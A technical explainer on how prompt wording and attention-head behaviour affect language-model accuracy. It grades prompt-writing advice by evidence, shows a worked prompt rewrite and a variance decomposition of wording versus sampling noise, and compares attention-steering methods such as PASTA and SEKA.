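If wording affects how strongly heads respond, better wording should make a model's answers more reliable. The findings suggest seven pieces of advice. Advice can fail even when the mechanism behind it is plausible, so the table separates advice researchers have tested by changing prompts from advice they have only inferred.

| Advice | Finding behind it | Grade |
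|---|---|---|
| Use examples that fit only one task | An ambiguous example strengthens the heads for a competing task | Tested directly |
| Put needed facts near the start or end of a long list | The positional signal blurs in the middle | Tested directly |
| Remove irrelevant names and text | Some heads favour any word already in the prompt | Tested directly, with exceptions |
| Repeat the name where a pronoun could mean two people | A pronoun needs a head to link it to a name | Inferred |
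| Name the task in plain words | Lexical task heads respond more strongly in successful prompts | Inferred |
| Keep subject and verb close | Nouns in between weaken agreement | Inferred, weakly |
| Say whether the text or general knowledge should prevail | Different heads promote the two answers | Unsupported |

### Advice that researchers have tested

The advice on examples has the largest measured effect. In the number-list test by Yang and colleagues, one ambiguous example reduced accuracy on the intended task to zero. The test used a small model and a simple task, so larger models may do better. Before using a set of examples, it is worth checking whether a second rule also fits all of them.

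In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen3 models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer to a question. The models did worst when that passage was in the middle, which fits the blurred positional signal that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found there. However, moving one fact to the end pushes another towards the middle, so reordering helps only if the writer knows which facts matter. Shortening the list avoids this problem.

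Irrelevant text can change a model's answer. When Niu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B about Greece, the sentence about Iraq changed its answer. Commercial models have the same weakness to some degree. In *Brittlebench* (2026), changing words or adding context lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy about as much as that of open models. Padding the prompt did much less harm, so length alone isn't the problem.

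But some unnecessary text can help. Niu and colleagues found that, on average, a sentence on a related topic raised the right answer's logit, while unrelated text slightly lowered it in most of their models. So it makes sense to delete stray names and facts but keep text that shows what kind of answer the question needs.

### Advice inferred from mechanisms

Replacing an unclear pronoun with a name removes a step that a head such as L13H6 in Qwen3-1.7B would otherwise perform. The closest tests of this advice concern ambiguity in general. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that the stronger models were about 10 to 15 points less accurate on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. Giving GPT-4o mini retrieved documents widened its gap from 5.4 to 16.4 points, so extra context doesn't necessarily settle what a question means. The ambiguous questions may also have been harder for other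 reasons.

*Agent-Based Detection and Resolution of Incompleteness and Ambiguity* (2025) describes a fairer test, in which AI agents resolved unclear or incomplete questions before a model answered them. Accuracy improved on almost all datasets, but not where the questions were already clear.

Repeating names can also cause errors. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name much more often when an irrelevant sentence repeated the correct name. GPT-2 is an old model, and the extra name did not replace a pronoun, but the result is a reason to repeat names only where a pronoun would be unclear.

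The argument for naming the task in a prompt is that strengthening lexical task heads repaired some failed prompts. But the prompts that Yang and colleagues compared differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of naming the task.

Finer choices of style may make little difference. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 prompts that asked models to evaluate text, and tested whether six features, including the role given to the model, the sentence structure and the choice of verb, explained how much different models agreed. None explained more than random groupings of the prompts did. Models can agree and still be wrong, but the result gives little support to advice about particular verbs or roles.

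The advice to keep subject and verb close has the weakest mechanistic support. In the agreement tests, most errors came from nouns between the two, not from distance alone. Those tests also measured which verb a model would write next. In a prompt, the user has already written the verb, so the results are weak evidence of whether the model will understand the sentence.

Liu and Chu measured how far different edits to a prompt moved the model's internal vectors. Rearranging words moved them further than replacing a word with a synonym. In Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved them further than formatting errors, and paraphrases moved them least. A larger movement doesn't prove that the answers got worse, but researchers have also tested how typing errors affect answers. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode lost 14.7 percentage points of accuracy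 on average when the researchers added keyboard errors. Proofreading a prompt therefore has better support than moving its subjects closer to its verbs.

### Saying or marking which text matters

It is reasonable to state in the prompt whether the user trusts a document more than general knowledge, because the model can't determine this on its own. There is little evidence that stating it is enough. An instruction to ignore the context backfired in GPT-2 XL, but that model was not trained to follow instructions, so newer models may do better.

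Li, Niu and colleagues used prompts of the form "Previously, [old fact]. Currently, [new fact]", followed by a question. The word "Currently" indicates that the new fact should prevail, but Qwen3-4B favoured it only 45% of the time. Putting double asterisks around the text to be emphasised raised this to 58%. The same marks raised it from 38% to 46% in Qwen3-14B, but only from 55% to 58% in Gemma 3 4B. Marking a passage is therefore worth trying, though the model may still not favour it.

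Capital letters also attract attention. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) put the words containing the answer in capitals and everything else in lower case. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of attention on those words by 2.05 percentage points and accuracy by 1.85. The largest average gain was 8.95 points. Alternating capitals, as in "aNsWeR", attracted even more attention but lowered accuracy, by up to 13.96 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

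Users can't rely on the gains from capitals, because the researchers already knew which words to capitalise. In a multiple-choice question, capitalising them means marking the right option, so a gain of under two points looks small. The reasoning models' accuracy typically changed by less than half a point. These models seem to ignore letter case, though GPT-5.4's thinking mode did not protect it from typing errors.

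### An ambiguous prompt rewritten

This invented prompt has several of the problems described above:

> Anna met Maria after Tom got back from Lisbon. She will send the budget by Christmas, which the office celebrates on 7 January. For "Ravi will book the room by 3 May", the answer is "Ravi, 3 May". What is the answer for the budget?

A clearer version would be:

> For each note, give the person responsible and the deadline. If a note states the date of a holiday, use that date instead of the usual one.
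>
> Ravi asked Mei to book the room by 3 May: Mei, 3 May
>
> Omar will call Ravi by 9 June: Omar, 9 June
>
> Maria will send the budget by Christmas, which the office celebrates on 7 January:

Replacing "She" with "Maria" adds information that only the writer had, since even a perfect coreference head could not have reliably chosen between Anna and Maria. Deleting the first sentence removes Anna, Tom and Lisbon, any of which could have become a more probable answer just by appearing in the prompt.

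The new opening states the task, which the model previously had to infer from "So?" and one example. That example fitted two rules, because Ravi is both the person responsible and the first person named. In the new examples, the responsible person comes second in one and first in the other, so copying the first or last name mentioned no longer works. The extra example has a small drawback because it adds names that the model might repeat.

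The sentence about holidays deals with a conflict between the note and the model's memory, which probably favours 25 December. This change has the least evidence behind it. The prompt is too short for the position of its facts to matter much.

### Checking whether wording or chance causes the variation

A better way to check whether the rewrite helped is to write several paraphrases of each version and run each paraphrase several times. If each version is run only once, sampling could produce the difference between the answers. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) use this design in *Mapping from Meaning* to separate sensitivity to wording from sampling noise.

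Their method compares the meanings of free-form answers, but the arithmetic is simpler if each answer is either right or wrong. Let $p_i$ be the share of right answers for paraphrase $i$, $k$ the number of paraphrases and $\bar p$ the average share. The total variance then splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{wording}}$$

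Suppose two models each answer four paraphrases ten times, and both are right in 28 of the 40 runs:

| | Right answers for each paraphrase | Sampling | Wording | Share due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7, 8, 7, 6 | 0.205 | 0.005 | 2% |
| Model B | 10, 10, 8, 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 | 81% |

Model A's answers are uncertain however the user phrases the question. Model B is nearly always right with three wordings and always wrong with a fourth, so avoiding that wording would help.

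The share due to wording is rarely exactly zero, because chance makes the averages differ a little. Cox and colleagues give a baseline of roughly $1/n$ for a model that wording doesn't affect, where $n$ is the number of runs per paraphrase. Here that is 10%. With two paraphrases and six runs each, the baseline is 16.7%, but on trivia questions the share was 34% for Llama 2 and 38% for its chat version. Chat training may therefore have made Llama 2 more sensitive to wording, although these are old models.

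If the number of runs is limited, new paraphrases of a prompt are usually more informative than extra repeats of the same wording. Cox and colleagues tested how well disagreement among GPT-3.5's answers to trivia questions distinguished wrong answers from right ones. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, 12 runs of one wording scored 83.5, and three runs of each of four wordings scored 87.4.

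Repeating a single prompt can't reveal the effect of its wording, because that effect is the same in every run. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models to rate text, therefore recommends testing every combination of prompt and model several times. The relative effects of prompt choice and repeated sampling also depend on what the researcher measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variance in output quality and repeated sampling explained 11%. For output quantity, prompts explained 4% and sampling 34%.

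Several details can spoil the check:

- At temperature zero, repeated runs are almost identical, so any difference between paraphrases looks like an effect of wording, even if the model was close to a tie.
- A paraphrase that changes the meaning should change the answer. AI judges can screen for this, as in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, where the researchers then ran each accepted paraphrase four times.
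- Answers need comparing by meaning. Using a model as the judge greatly reduced the variation between prompts that Hua and colleagues measured.

A user can also ask the model directly whom a pronoun refers to. *Correct-Detect* (2025) does this with sentences in which "she" could be Chloe or Emma. It lets the model call the pronoun ambiguous, and compares three responses to each sentence. Users can't rely on the model to raise the problem itself, because *Knowing but Not Showing* found that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask for clarification.

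### Changing attention directly

Anyone who can run a model on their own hardware can change its attention without changing the prompt. PASTA (2023) reduces attention to everything outside a chosen passage, but only in selected heads. SpotLight (2025) raises attention to the passage in every head where that attention falls below a target. InstABoost, introduced in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025), adds the same constant to the passage's attention scores in all heads.

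If the passage normally receives a share $a$ of a head's attention, the methods change it as follows:

$$\text{PASTA: } \frac{a}{a+\alpha(1-a)} \qquad \text{SpotLight: } \frac{t}{t+(1-a)} \qquad \text{InstABoost: } \frac{Ma}{Ma+(1-a)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is usually 0.01, $t$ is SpotLight's target and $M$ is the strength of the boost. The table applies the formulas to two heads, with $t = 0.3$ and $M = 5$.

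| Method | Head that starts at 0.20 | Head that starts at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA, if it selects the head | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| SpotLight | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| InstABoost | 0.56 | 0.09 |

PASTA leaves the first head with almost no attention for the rest of the prompt. SpotLight brings both heads close to its target, even though the second had mostly been attending to something else. InstABoost largely preserves the difference between the two heads.

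Guardieiro and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 8B, using them to emphasise the instruction in each prompt. The table shows the share of successful responses.

| Method | Adopting a persona | Expressing an emotion | Answering questions | Avoiding toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| PASTA | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| SpotLight | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
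| InstABoost | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

All three methods clearly helped with emotions. None improved on the plain instruction for answering questions or avoiding toxic text, although the differences there are within the margin of error. Too much emphasis on the instruction can make the model neglect the question. When SpotLight's target was set high, a model told to sound sad described its sadness instead of answering "How do you define art?"

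PASTA has practical drawbacks too. According to *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), finding suitable heads takes one run per head for every example, and the recommended steering strength worsened performance on an instruction-following test. Li, Niu and colleagues found that on long prompts, PASTA increased the time per prompt from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds and nearly doubled memory use.

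Their own method, SEKA, adds only 0.03 seconds because it changes the key vectors before the model computes attention:

$$k' = k + g\,P k$$

The matrix $P$ picks out directions in which a word's key changes when the word becomes relevant to the question, and $g$ sets the strength. SEKA acts only on heads whose keys respond clearly to relevance. In the test with old and new facts, SEKA made Qwen3-4B favour the new fact 99% of the time, compared with 97% for PASTA and 58% for asterisks. In Gemma 3 12B, SEKA also reached 99%, but PASTA only 68%.

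Choosing the right heads seems to matter more than choosing the right directions, at least in Qwen3-4B. Steering the selected heads in random directions still achieved 95% on the same test. With random directions and no head selection, the model scored 37 on a task that involved rewriting pronouns, compared with 91 without steering.

SEKA also improved the models' use of the middle passages in the test with 30 passages, whereas PASTA generally made the results worse. But this required knowing roughly which passages to emphasise. Emphasising all 30 slightly worsened the original problem. The best emphasis can also change during reasoning. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results from shifting the emphasis than from keeping it fixed.

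### Why the output doesn't reveal a conflict between heads

Suppose a model names Anna when the right answer is Maria. A head may have linked "she" to the wrong person, or the right head may have responded too weakly to overcome an MLP that favours whichever name comes first in a sentence. The model may also have given Maria the higher probability, but random sampling picked Anna. Repeated runs can identify a sampling error, but they can't always distinguish the other two causes, because both can produce exactly the same probabilities.

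Even access to those probabilities would not show whether heads were in conflict, because a small lead for Anna could be the sum of large opposing contributions or of small ones that agree. Liu and Chu's account adds another difficulty because it explains sensitivity to wording without attributing it to heads.

A prompt rewrite that fixes an error doesn't identify its cause either. Replacing "she" with "Maria" changes the tokens, the length of the prompt and the number of times the name appears, and each of these affects many heads and MLPs. Steering has a similar limitation, because extra attention to a passage can make up for a fault elsewhere. Asking the model to explain its mistake only produces more text. To show that two heads conflict, a researcher has to change each head's output while keeping the prompt the same, and measure how the answer changes.
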